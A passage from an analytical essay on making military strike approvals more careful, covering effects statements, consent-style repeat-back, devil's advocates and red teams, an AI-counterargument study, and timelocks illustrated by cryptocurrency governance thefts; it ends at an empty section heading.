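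Courts commonly treat an effect as foreseeable if it is likely enough that a person of ordinary prudence would consider it in reaching a decision, a test from the appeals court in *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1992). The effect must also have a reasonably close causal connection to the agency's action. In *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a truck safety agency did not have to study pollution from Mexican trucks entering the country, because it had no power to keep the trucks out.

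*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) strengthened these limits. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil from Utah's Uinta Basin after preparing an impact statement of about 3,600 pages. An appeals court set the approval aside, partly because the board had not fully examined the effects of more drilling at one end and more refining at the other. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, held that agencies need not study the effects of other projects separate in time or place, even if those effects are foreseeable. He also held that courts must defer substantially to an agency's choices about how far to look and in how much detail, and that a flaw in the statement does not by itself void the approval. Three other justices reached the same result on the narrower ground that the board could not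 lawfully have rejected the railway because of the oil it would carry.

The ruling is a poor guide for military orders, though it may be sensible for railways, where opponents can use the courts to delay a project for years. Enemy retaliation is a separate decision by someone the signer does not control. A statement that left it out for that reason would omit what may be the largest effect of the strike. The test of ordinary prudence works better. Under that test, the author should include an effect if a prudent signer would want to know about it before deciding.

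NEPA's history also helps define "plausible". Federal rules once required agencies to analyze the worst case when information was missing. In 1986 regulators replaced that with a duty to consider catastrophic effects, even improbable ones, if credible scientific evidence supported them and the analysis was not pure conjecture. The government withdrew those regulations in 2025, but the distinction between improbable effects and conjectural ones remains useful. Stored explosives under the warehouse belong in the worst plausible case because drone workshops sometimes hold warheads.

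### Do people understand what they are told?

An accurate statement can still leave its reader uninformed. The best evidence of this comes from medical consent forms. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies of people who had agreed to join clinical trials. Most participants knew that they could withdraw, but only a small minority understood the risks or the random assignment of treatments. *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) partly attributes this poor understanding to forms that are long, legalistic and written at an 11th-grade reading level.

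One remedy is to have patients restate what they have heard before they sign, so that the clinician can correct mistakes. Clinicians call this "repeat-back", or "teach-back" when patients explain in their own words. *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (Fink et al., 2010) reports a trial of repeat-back with 575 patients at seven US veterans' hospitals who were about to have one of four operations. All the patients used a computer-based consent process, and a randomly chosen group also had to repeat back the main points. That group scored 71.4 percent on a comprehension test, compared with 68.2 percent for the others. The difference was statistically significant but small, and both groups still got more than a quarter of the test wrong.

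Reviews of many trials are more favorable. Glaser and colleagues (2020) examined 60 attempts to improve patients' understanding of medical and surgical procedures, and counted how many did significantly better than ordinary consent. Written materials succeeded in 6 of 14 cases, audiovisual materials in 15 of 27, interactive digital tools in 11 of 13, and discussion with a test or teach-back in 3 of 3. The last group is very small, and the counts do not show how large the improvements were, since a gain as small as the one Fink and colleagues found would count as a success.

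Better documents can also improve understanding. Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013), in *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, reviewed 54 methods tested in randomized trials with research participants. In their pooled results, improved forms and longer discussions both raised understanding, while multimedia presentations did not do so reliably.

Asking people whether they understand is less reliable than checking. *Enhancing informed consent through multimedia tools in pediatric spinal surgery* lists reasons people claim to understand when they do not: they overestimate their grasp, want to seem competent or hesitate to admit confusion. An officer in front of a general has all of these reasons. Clinicians often don't check. In a 2021 survey cited in *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, only 17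 percent of internal medicine residents routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans back to them.

These results may not fully apply to military signers. Officers know more about weapons than patients know about surgery, so they may have fewer misunderstandings to correct. But a signer may read 30 similar statements in a shift and stop paying attention, while a patient usually faces an operation once.

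### How statements go bad

The easiest way to fill in a statement is to copy the last one. Phrases such as "risk to civilians is low" then appear in every file, and signers learn to skip them. Reviewers should strike out any sentence that would be equally true of most other orders. Software can mark text that matches earlier statements, although repetition is legitimate when two targets are alike.

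A statement can also fail by including too much detail. Agencies write long environmental impact statements partly to protect themselves in court, and a planner who fears blame may write too much for a similar reason. In 2023 Congress limited most impact statements to 150 pages and unusually complex ones to 300, not counting appendices. A signer with half an hour needs a limit of about one page, with the evidence attached. Because authors could then bury bad news in the attachments, anything that could change the decision has to stay on the page.

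Who writes the statement matters more than its format. Planners who want a strike have reason to play up its benefits and say little about its harms. Since 2023 the National Environmental Policy Act has allowed a project's sponsor to prepare the impact statement under the agency's supervision, which saves the agency work but lets the party with the most to gain write the first draft. For a strike, the planners should describe only the act, the expected result and the likely harm from waiting. An analyst outside their chain of command should write the rest and include both estimates where the analyst and the planners disagree. This takes fewer staff than a red team, a group assigned to challenge the plan, and an order with serious consequences may need both.

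Facts also go out of date at different speeds. The number of people in a building can change within an hour and the use of the building within weeks, while the thickness of its walls may stay the same for decades. A single age limit for all evidence therefore makes little sense. Each fact needs its own date, and someone should recheck the fastest-changing ones just before the strike. In 2009, the Joint Chiefs of Staff called collateral damage estimates "perishable". *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a 2022 Pentagon program that would have addressed this problem by mapping where civilians were in real time. The administration ended the program in 2025.

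Casualty estimates can look much more exact than they are. Both editions of the methodology warn against presenting the estimate as a "casualty count", yet the 2009 edition tells analysts to round the total up to a whole number. A commander who sees "4" may not remember that a slightly different aim point would have raised the estimate to 16. A range is more honest, provided someone checks it against actual outcomes. If analysts give ranges that they expect to be right 90 percent of the time, about 90 of every 100 outcomes should fall inside them.

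The US military had apparently not made that comparison by 2018, when Just Security's *Civilian Casualties*, co-written by the military analyst Larry Lewis, found that nobody had ever calibrated the formal process against real-world data. The Pentagon maintains that it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes, according to Defense Daily. Even a proper comparison could mislead, because the military's own counts of civilian deaths after strikes may be too low, and estimates that matched them would wrongly seem accurate. Outside sources, such as hospitals and local investigators, would have to supply some of the figures.

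Statements can still include numbers. US rules of engagement used to set a casualty cutoff, and a strike expected to exceed it needed approval from a more senior commander. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that such a figure is a "forcing mechanism" that makes commanders discuss how much civilian harm they will accept. A rough number can prompt that discussion, as long as nobody treats a strike just below the cutoff as safe.

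### Asking the signer to restate the effects

A signer can restate an effects statement from memory, as a patient restates a surgeon's explanation. Someone from outside the planning staff asks what the order will do, whom it may harm, and what would make it wrong. If the signer answers incorrectly, they reread the statement before signing.

Suppose each statement takes four minutes to write. For the 50 most serious orders in a day of 1,000, with three signers each, the statements would add 10 person-hours to the 75 that the force already spends reviewing them. Requiring one signer to write a statement for each of the 1,000 orders would take 67 hours, and a signer with 86 seconds per order would not have time to write one. The force therefore has time to require statements for orders like order 114, but not for every order.

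Fink and colleagues found an average gain of only three points, but that average does not show how often repeat-back caught a complete misunderstanding, which is the error that matters most here. The first question would have exposed the colonel's mistake about Order 114. It is reasonable to spend four minutes guarding against such a mistake before an irreversible strike.

A signer can restate a false statement perfectly, so restating won't reveal that the statement omits a pumping station or relies on an old image. Signers who handle many orders will also develop stock answers. The questioner can make that harder by varying the questions, for example by asking which fact on the page is the oldest, or which alternative the signer rejected and why.

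## Briefing the signer on the case against the order

An effects statement contains only what its writers knew and thought worth including. If everyone involved mistakenly believes that a warehouse holds drone parts, a clear and honest statement can still be wrong. An adversarial briefing can catch such errors because someone is assigned to look for them.

### Four ways to argue against an order

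A *devil's advocate* is a person assigned to argue against a proposal, whatever their own view. The name comes from the Catholic Church, which in 1587 began assigning someone to argue against each candidate for sainthood, as the psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In *dialectical inquiry*, the decision-maker hears the case for the plan and the case for a second plan built on opposite assumptions. A *red team* is a group that challenges a plan and may also play the opponent. In a *pre-mortem*, a method devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, the planners imagine that the plan has already failed, and each writes down why.

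For Order 114, the strike on the warehouse, the four methods might produce the following:

| Method | What the colonel would hear about Order 114 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | The newest image is 77 days old, and the software's 94 percent score rests on it. Waiting two days for a reconnaissance flight would cost little. | Offers no better plan, and listeners may dismiss it as an act |
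| Dialectical inquiry | A rival plan assumes that the workshop has moved. It would find the new site from the air, then hit the delivery trucks on an empty road. | Needs a second group of planners, and both plans may share a mistake |
| Red team | Speaking as the enemy: "We moved the workshop after your spring strike. If you bomb the old building, we will film the hospital and attack your waterworks." | Takes the most people and time, and the team may misjudge the enemy |
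| Pre-mortem | It is next week and the strike has gone badly. One planner writes that the building was empty, and the engineer writes that the hospital ran out of water. | Relies on the imagination of the people who made the plan |

A devil's advocate can prepare in about an hour. That would be enough for Order 114, because somebody on the staff already knows about each of its main faults. A red team takes more effort, which is worthwhile when the enemy's reaction matters more than the target, for example before the first strike of a campaign. Pre-mortems take little effort, and they help people who have doubts but don't want to seem disloyal, since everyone has to explain an imagined failure. The experiments described below tested devil's advocates, dialectical inquiry and real disagreement, so the case for military red teams and pre-mortems rests more on experience and common sense.

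### Is an assigned critic better than none?

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had small groups of business students analyze a company's situation and recommend a strategy. Some groups used devil's advocacy, some used dialectical inquiry, and some worked toward consensus. Judges rated the recommendations and the assumptions behind them. Both forms of argument led to better recommendations than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry also led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together.

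Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, found that groups using either form of argument did significantly better than their average member did alone. The recommendations may have been better because arguing helped the groups use what individual members knew.

The loss of goodwill may not be inevitable. *The Boundaries Extended* (Chanin and Simko, 1991) repeated the 1986 design with 16 groups of four students and eight groups of four managers, but replaced the written case with a business simulation. This time, participants were more satisfied with the two forms of argument than with consensus. Groups using dialectical inquiry also put more money into factories and research than the others, which the researchers treated as better long-term planning. That measure is doubtful because a company can invest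 too much. The study also had only two groups of managers for each method. Still, it makes the evidence mixed on whether adversarial briefings would sour relations among a commander's staff.

De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that in Schwenk's (1990) meta-analysis of experiments, people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. They also warn that the benefit of disagreement disappears quickly as conflict becomes more intense, which is a reason for critics to criticize the order rather than the planners' competence.

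These studies show that an assigned critic is usually better than none, but not why. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) point out in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* that techniques such as devil's advocacy also impose a structure on the discussion. Some of the benefit attributed to the criticism may therefore come from the structure.

### Critics who mean it

Nemeth has argued for decades that role-played criticism is a poor substitute for *authentic dissent*, meaning disagreement by someone who holds the opposing view. In an experiment begun in 1998, groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. All the participants favored less than $150,000. The researchers had scripted every message that a participant seemed to receive from the others. In some groups, one member argued for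 a much larger sum and appeared to believe in it. In others, the same arguments came from a member whom the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate.

Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter considered both sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting their original position, so the exercise seems to have helped them convince themselves they had been right.

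Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether it would help if the group knew what the devil's advocate really thought. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed the same comments in every version. In three versions the accomplice played devil's advocate, and the others either did not know the advocate's own view, knew that the advocate privately disagreed with the assigned argument, or knew that the advocate agreed with it. The number and quality of solutions that participants proposed did not differ significantly between these three versions. Participants produced more solutions, and more creative ones, only when the dissenter had not been asked to object.

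Signers are partly right to discount an assigned critic. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 orders have a serious flaw. If a critic must object to every order, the chance of a flaw stays at 5 percent until the signer hears the critic's arguments. Suppose instead that an analyst objects only when worried, which happens with 40 of the 50 flawed orders and 95 of the 950 sound ones. An objection from that analyst raises the chance of a flaw to 40 in 135, or about 30 percent, before the analyst gives any reasons.

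But this cannot explain why listeners still did not benefit in the version where everyone knew that the devil's advocate believed the argument. Nemeth's explanation is that people respond differently to someone playing a part because they cannot hope to change that person's mind. If so, signers may take a critic less seriously just because the rules require one.

Both experiments measured what ideas people came up with, and neither tested whether they reached the right decision. That matters for military orders, where a briefing helps largely by supplying plain facts. The colonel needs to know that the newest image is 77 days old, whether or not the person who mentions it cares about the warehouse.

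### Finding facts that only one person knows

Real disagreement also affects what a group tries to find out. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members favored the same option beforehand, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. The members' confidence explained much of the difference. A staff that is sure about the warehouse will ask for a sharper picture of it and is unlikely to ask which analysts have doubts.

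Order 114 resembles what psychologists call a hidden profile, a problem that a group can solve only by combining information its members hold separately. Here the engineer, the analyst and the planners each held a part. Groups are bad at such problems. In the original 1985 experiment, as Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues recount, 83 percent of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18 percent did when it was split among them. Members tend to discuss what everybody already knows, and they often start bargaining over their initial preferences before they have shared their information.

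The 1985 experiment found no benefit from disagreement. Groups with two opposed factions found the best option 12 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for groups that agreed. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues ran a more careful test, in which 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups whose members disagreed did significantly better, even if none of them had initially preferred the right candidate, and better still if one of them had. They did better mainly because disagreement led to more intensive discussion.

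A dissenter can therefore be useful even when wrong. An officer who wrongly believes and argues that the warehouse is a school may still prompt the staff to look up who last visited the building. The drop from 83 to 18 percent is also a good reason to write the effects statement first, because collecting the facts in one place removes much of the difficulty critics would otherwise face.

Assigned and real dissent may work best together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) examines the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action. Groups of three divided money between two alternatives over several rounds. The tendency weakened in groups that had both real disagreement at the outset and a devil's advocate. A commander deciding whether to extend a bombing campaign that has achieved little faces a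 similar choice, though giving up is not always right.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Read alone, Schwenk's work supports using devil's advocates, while Nemeth's supports abolishing them. Most of the conflict comes from differences in what they compared and what they measured.

| Study | Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schweiger and colleagues, 1986 | Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry against consensus | Judges' ratings of recommendations | Both beat consensus |
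| Schwenk, 1990 | A devil's advocate against none | Quality of judgments | Better with a devil's advocate |
| Nemeth and colleagues, 2001 | A devil's advocate against a sincere dissenter using the same words | Number and quality of solutions | Sincere dissent was better |
| Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002 | Real disagreement against a devil's advocate | Bias in the search for information | Real disagreement reduced it more |
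| Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006 | Real disagreement against agreement | Whether the group found the right answer | Better with disagreement |
| Greitemeyer and colleagues, 2009 | Real disagreement and a devil's advocate, separately and together | Persistence with a failing choice | Lower in groups with both |

The studies suggest that a devil's advocate is better than no critic, and that a person who really disagrees is better than a devil's advocate. This ranking is only approximate, because a group can have more ideas without making a better choice, and because the participants, students and managers choosing a strategy or a job candidate, risked much less than officers approving a strike. It still implies that whoever organizes the briefing should first ask the people who know the target whether any of them would refuse to sign. If someone would, that person should brief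 the signer. Otherwise, the organizer should assign a critic.

### Israel's devil's advocate unit

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise. Israel's intelligence analysts had persuaded themselves that war was unlikely. After a commission of inquiry, Israeli military intelligence set up a small unit to argue against its own assessments and examine unlikely scenarios. A colonel leads the unit and reports directly to the head of military intelligence. This gives the unit access to the top and independence from the analysts whose work it challenges, both of which critics often lack.

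The head of the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit tried in September 2023 to warn of a possible Hamas attack, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. By the officer's account, two papers, dated 21 and 26 September, went to all military and political decision-makers. The officer also presented the argument at an annual intelligence assessment on 26 September and at a weekly debate in front of the head of military intelligence the next day. Hamas attacked ten days later and killed about 1,200 people.

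Authentic dissent did no better. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study for the US research institute IDA, concludes that senior officials ignored their analysts' warnings. It quotes an email that V., a non-commissioned officer in the intelligence corps' Unit 8200, sent to senior intelligence officers shortly before the attack. V. wrote that the Hamas plan was no longer only on paper and that it was time to warn the nation. A lieutenant colonel had answered V.'s warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me". *IDF honors Unit 8200 officer who warned before Oct. 7* (Kempinski, 2026) reports that three years later Israel's chief of staff honored an officer of the unit, also identified as V., for warning of a large surprise attack.

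In *50 years and one day*, Milshtein (2026) blames groupthink, contempt for the enemy and overconfidence in technology, and finds many of the same patterns in 1973. In *Military Intelligence moves to the battlefield*, Ben Kimon (2026) describes reforms meant to bring intelligence closer to the battlefield and overcome arrogance and flawed assumptions. Better attitudes would help, but Israel had studied the 1973 failure for fifty years without producing them.

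Readers could find the warnings interesting and do nothing, because no decision depended on a reply. A critic of a specific order is in a stronger position, since the approval process can require the signer to wait until the planners respond.

Hindsight also makes the September papers look more persuasive than they may have seemed at the time. A unit whose job is to argue for unlikely events will usually be wrong, and its readers learn to expect that. Judging how seriously they should have taken this warning would require knowing how many the unit had issued before. Even a warning of an unlikely event can justify a small precaution, though. If the burden of a precaution is a thousandth of the harm it would prevent, it is worth taking whenever the chance of needing it is above 0.1 percent.

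### Red teams before American strikes

The raid that killed Osama bin Laden is the best-known case in which a president heard from a red team before approving an operation. By spring 2011, CIA analysts had traced a courier to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and some of them were about 95 percent sure that bin Laden lived there. Shortly before the decision, Michael Leiter, the director of the National Counterterrorism Center, asked analysts who had not helped build the case to look for other explanations. Their estimates went as low as 40 percent. President Obama ordered the raid anyway and later described the odds on television as 55 to 45.

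The red team's purpose was to make sure that the president knew how uncertain the evidence was. It did not change the decision, but his own estimate suggests that he understood the uncertainty. Leiter argued that even 40 percent odds were far better than any other lead had offered in years. If the president had approved the raid believing the odds were 95 percent, he might have planned less carefully for finding a stranger in the house.

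The review also had a drawback. The red team had no new evidence, so the president received several different probabilities based on the same facts. He later complained to the journalist Mark Bowden that such numbers can disguise uncertainty. Critics should therefore give the reasons for their estimates. If a critic says "Forty percent, because nobody has seen his face," the signer knows what further evidence would settle the matter.

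A mistaken drone strike in Kabul led the Pentagon to adopt red teams for ordinary strikes. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at the city's airport, a US drone crew followed a white Toyota for about eight hours and mistook its driver for a bomber. The driver worked for an aid group and had been carrying water containers. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force inspector general attributed the error partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs, and recommended placing people with the strike team to question its assumptions.

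The Pentagon's civilian-harm action plan of August 2022 called for red teams to counter such biases in targeting, and an instruction of December 2023 made the plan's approach standing policy. This use of red teams was promising because a crew that has watched a car for eight hours has interpreted each stop in light of the last, and a newcomer might ask what an ordinary driver's day would look like from the air. But the administration ended the wider program in 2025 and cut its staff, as Allam reported, so the requirement is now at most a formality. The red teams did not operate long enough for anyone to judge their results.

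### Language models as devil's advocates

A language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, can produce objections in seconds and has no career to risk. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help a junior member who disagrees with the seniors in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. They divided 96 people into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups used online chat to choose a contractor and an employee to promote. The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bolder one. The seniors could decide whether the junior received a bonus, so disagreeing with them seemed risky.

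Every group made one choice without AI and one with it. In half the groups, OpenAI's GPT-4o posted its own counterargument after every eight messages, usually as a question. In the other half, the junior could also send GPT-4o private objections, which it reworded and posted as its own so that the seniors could not tell who disagreed with them.

Juniors rated the decision process 3.79 out of 7 on average without AI, 4.92 when the AI gave counterarguments, and 2.92 when it relayed their objections. Relaying objections also lowered their sense that they could safely speak up, from 4.25 to 3.17, while the counterarguments alone left it about the same. Juniors had expected the AI to get their views considered, but then saw the seniors dismiss them. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it".

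Lee, Kim and colleagues earlier reported similar gains in satisfaction from AI counterarguments among 48 people in 12 groups, in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025). The juniors' scores in the two papers match so closely that the groups are probably the same, so the earlier paper should not count as independent confirmation. Only 12 juniors tried each version of the system.

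The groups' final decisions followed the seniors' preference about 80 percent of the time, and the AI's counterarguments left those decisions largely unchanged. If AI criticism makes people feel better about a decision without affecting it, signers may believe that an order has survived a serious challenge when nobody considered the objections. The experiment could not show whether the AI improved the decisions, because the tasks had no correct answer.

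GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models can raise better objections. Better objections would help with participants who found GPT-4o's questions irrelevant, but not with those who ignored it because it was a machine. The relayed messages failed as Nemeth's experiments would predict, because rewording removed any sign that a person in the group believed them.

A better use of a model is to have it find objections for a person to present. For Order 114, a model could compare the date of the image with the date of the software's score, find the pumping station on a city map, and draft the five strongest objections in a minute or two. A human critic would check them, drop the weak ones and present the rest as their own judgment. The model would need access to more than the planners' incomplete file. If it used the same images and databases as the targeting software, it could easily repeat the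 software's mistakes.

### Designing the briefing

The briefing should take place before the signer has expressed a view. In Nemeth's experiment on compensation, participants had already taken a position when they met the devil's advocate, and they defended it. The researchers did not vary the timing, so this is only suggestive, but it makes sense that people listen better when they have no stated position to retract. The colonel should hear the case against Order 114 before learning that the commanding general has signed. The briefing should not come too early in the planning, though, because Chief Learning Officer's *Cultivating Constructive Devil's Advocates* warns that people stop proposing options if someone attacks their first suggestions. The best time is after the planners have finished and before anyone has signed.

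Critics need the same data as the planners, including raw images, the software's error rates and the names of the analysts who worked on the target. A critic who sees only the finished file can find contradictions in it but cannot tell what it leaves out. Secrecy is the usual reason for limiting access, and sometimes a good one. When it is, the organizer should pick critics who already have clearance, because critics without the evidence can offer only general doubts, which planners can easily dismiss.

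The planners' commander should not choose the critics, rate their performance or decide their next posting. An officer whose career depends on the person who wants the strike will tend to raise objections that the planners can easily answer. Critics from another command avoid this problem, though they may know less about the area. Using two critics helps because they can support each other and the group finds it harder to dismiss both, according to research on dissent reported in Chief Learning Officer. Officers who object on their own initiative need stronger protection than assigned critics do, since nobody ordered them to speak.

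Independent critics can also become predictable, and rotating the job keeps signers from tuning them out. After the briefing, each critic should say whether they would personally sign the order. In the 2001 experiment, knowing the advocate's real opinion did not make people more creative. But if a critic who has argued against 30 orders says this is the first they would refuse to sign, the colonel learns that the critic considers it worse than the others, which the arguments alone would not show.

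The planners should answer each main objection in writing before the signer decides. They can supply new evidence, change the order, or accept the risk and explain why. If the critics say the image is too old, the planners cannot reply that the software is 94 percent confident, because that score was calculated from the same image. They could order a reconnaissance flight or explain that a source saw drone parts in the building yesterday. The signer decides whether the answer is good enough. Three to five objections are enough, because a list of twenty lets the planners answer the easy ones at length and pass quickly over the rest.

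For large decisions, the planners can also write the case against their own plan. In Schlitz's interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, that does this after deciding to buy a stock. Staff spend several days writing pages on why the purchase is a mistake, and then have to answer questions about them. Nemeth considers this about as close to authentic dissent as a procedure can get, although she gives no figures on whether the firm's investments did better. Several days is too long for a single strike, but it is reasonable for a standing authorization that will cover hundreds.

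Ordinary briefings also take a lot of staff time. Suppose two critics each spend an hour on an order and then brief its three signers together for ten minutes. That takes 2 hours and 50 minutes of staff time per order, or about 142 person-hours a day for the 50 most serious of 1,000 daily orders. The force would need about 18 more people working eight hours each, not counting the time the planners spend on their answers. Briefing signers on all 1,000 orders would take about 354 people. One briefing can cover a list of 40 similar targets if the critics concentrate on how the planners chose the targets and on the five or six with the weakest evidence.

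## Enforcing a delay and making use of it

An enforced delay between the briefing and the order taking effect leaves time to check a critic's doubts, which may be ones that a single phone call could settle. Other people can also use the delay to look for mistakes, and the signer may think better with more time.

### Rules, buttons and timelocks

The cheapest way to enforce a delay is a written rule that nobody may sign during the first two hours, since this needs no equipment. But a signer can easily break the rule, and a colonel with a general waiting on the phone probably will. Reviewers might not find the breach in the timestamps until after the strike.

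Alternatively, a display can hide the approve button until the two hours are up. This also protects the colonel, who can truthfully tell the general that the system won't accept a signature yet. But the order still takes effect as soon as enough signers approve it, so nobody else can check it first.

A *timelock* adds that chance. It is software that holds an approved action for a fixed period, during which people can inspect and cancel it. Many cryptocurrency projects use timelocks to control changes to the programs that manage their money. The table below follows Order 114, the warehouse strike, through a process with a two-hour reading period before anyone can approve it and a six-hour timelock after approval.

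| Time | Step | What happens to Order 114 |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | File | The planners submit the order and its effects statement. No clock is running yet. |
| 15:00 | Start the reading period | The critics have briefed the signers, and the planners have answered in writing. The approve button stays off until 17:00. |
| 17:30 | Queue | The last of the three required signers approves. The software stores a digest of the order and sets the earliest release time, 23:30. |
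| 17:30 to 23:30 | Inspect | The intelligence unit, the engineer and a duty officer from another command read the exact order. The duty officer can cancel it. |
| 23:30 | Recheck | Someone confirms the facts that change fastest, such as who is in the nearby houses. |
| 23:30 to 03:30 | Execute or lapse | If the recheck finds nothing new, the software issues a release code. If nobody has used the code by 03:30, the approval expires. |

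If the planners filed the order by noon, the strike could still take place at 02:00, and the colonel would have hours to consider it instead of 20 minutes.

A cryptocurrency timelock controls the action itself, so nobody can bypass it unless the software has a flaw. A general could bypass a military timelock by phoning the squadron, because it controls only a message. The delay therefore holds only if aircrews refuse orders that arrive without a release code.

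The reading period must not start until the signers have the effects statement and the opposing case. If it started when the planners filed the order, they could deliver the statement ten minutes before the end, leaving the signers little time to read it. The timelock must start at the last required approval so that others can check what the signers approved. If the planners change the order in the meantime, the software treats it as a new order.

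Cancelling should be easier than approving, because planners can usually resubmit an order that was cancelled by mistake but can't undo a bombing. One officer should be able to cancel an order with immediate effect, and that officer must not depend on the people who approved it. The cryptocurrency naming service ENS lacked this independence. It held approved proposals for two days, but cancelling one required the same voting process as approving it, so an attacker with enough votes to approve a theft could also block its cancellation. As a stopgap, ENS assigned 3.8 million votes to a program that can only vote against proposals.

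The people who want an order must also be unable to switch off the delay. A request to shorten it should have to wait out the existing delay. A software flaw can still defeat this rule. OpenZeppelin's *TimelockController Vulnerability Post-mortem* describes a critical flaw in a timelock program the company publishes for others to use. The program checked whether a bundle of actions had waited long enough only after running it, so someone with permission to execute actions could include instructions that set the delay to zero and queued the bundle retroactively. OpenZeppelin found no critical case in which the flaw put assets at risk.

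### Thefts with and without a delay

Cryptocurrency thefts are a harsh test of enforced delays, because attackers can make millions by getting past them. In many projects, holders of a particular token can vote on changes to the software. Since the software controls the money, a proposed change can be a disguised attempt to steal it.

That happened in April 2022 at Beanstalk, a project whose currency was supposed to keep a stable value. According to Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability*, proposals there could take effect either after a full voting period or after 24 hours if two-thirds of the voting power supported them. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the attacker disguised a malicious proposal as a donation to Ukraine. The proposal referred to a program that the attacker had not yet published, so nobody could read what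 it would do.

*Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) describes what happened after the 24 hours passed. The attacker took out a $1 billion flash loan, which is borrowed and repaid within a single transaction, and used it to gain about 80 percent of the voting power. In the same transaction, the attacker published the program, voted for the proposal, executed it and repaid the loan. *SoK* (2024), a survey of such attacks, reports that Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept about $76 million. The attacker did send $250,000 to Ukraine.

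The one-day delay failed partly because it started before there was anything to inspect. It also started before the change was approved. According to CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*, the software checked that 24 hours had passed since someone *proposed* the change. Nothing required a wait after approval, and Immunefi's *Hack Analysis* attributes the theft to this lack of a delay between voting and execution. A delay at that point would have given people time to react to the sudden majority, although they would also have needed a rule against approving unpublished programs.

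Beanstalk's developers noticed the proposal. "We thought it was very strange," they said afterwards, but they did not realize an attack was under way. Nobody had the job of stopping a proposal merely because it was strange. The equivalent job for military orders would be simple to define. The inspector would cancel any order whose effects they couldn't determine.

Drift, a cryptocurrency trading platform, had no delay when attackers robbed it on 1 April 2026. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reports that the attackers misled two of the five members of its security council into signing harmful instructions in advance, and two signatures were enough to approve them. A signed instruction on Drift's network normally expires within minutes if nobody submits it, but the attackers used a feature that kept the signatures valid indefinitely. Drift reorganized the council on 27 March, which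 invalidated the signatures collected so far, but the attackers had replaced them by 30 March.

The same reorganization removed the timelock, according to TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist* (2026). Once the attackers had control, they took about $285 million in 31 withdrawals over roughly 12 minutes. In its *Recovery plan for affected users* (2026), Drift puts the loss at $295 million and says the security firm Mandiant confirmed North Korean involvement.

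BlockSec and TRM Labs both conclude that a timelock would have given Drift time to block the attack. That is probably true, but a delay helps only if someone is watching. SecurityWeek relays a different timeline, in which the attackers gained control five hours before the theft. If that is correct, nobody stopped them in those five hours, and a delay of an hour or two might have achieved nothing.

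Drift is also why approvals need an expiry date. A colonel who approves Order 114 on Monday relies on Monday's facts, so nobody should be able to use that signature three weeks later.

Later that month, a thief took $5.9 million from Wasabi Protocol in three minutes. Rekt's *Wasabi Protocol* (2026) reports that a single stolen key controlled all its vaults, with no timelock and no second signer. A monitoring company detected the theft as it happened, but there was no waiting period in which to act on the warning.

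When proposals have to wait, people can at least see an attack coming. In March 2026 someone spent about $1,800 on voting tokens to try to pass a proposal that could have drained about $1.08 million from Moonwell, a lending platform. The Block's *DeFi lender Moonwell faces governance attack* (2026) reported the attempt while the proposal was still pending, when other holders could outvote it or an emergency guardian could override it.

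These cases cannot show how often delays work, because large thefts attract detailed analysis and cancelled proposals mostly don't. BlockSec, which recommends timelocks, also sells security services, but its advice is plausible because the thieves at Drift and Wasabi needed only minutes. Secret military orders are harder to check than public proposals because only a few people can see them. Even Beanstalk's proposal, which anyone could inspect, got through. The process for military orders therefore has to specify who reviews each order and what each reviewer checks.

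### Does more time improve the signer's judgment?

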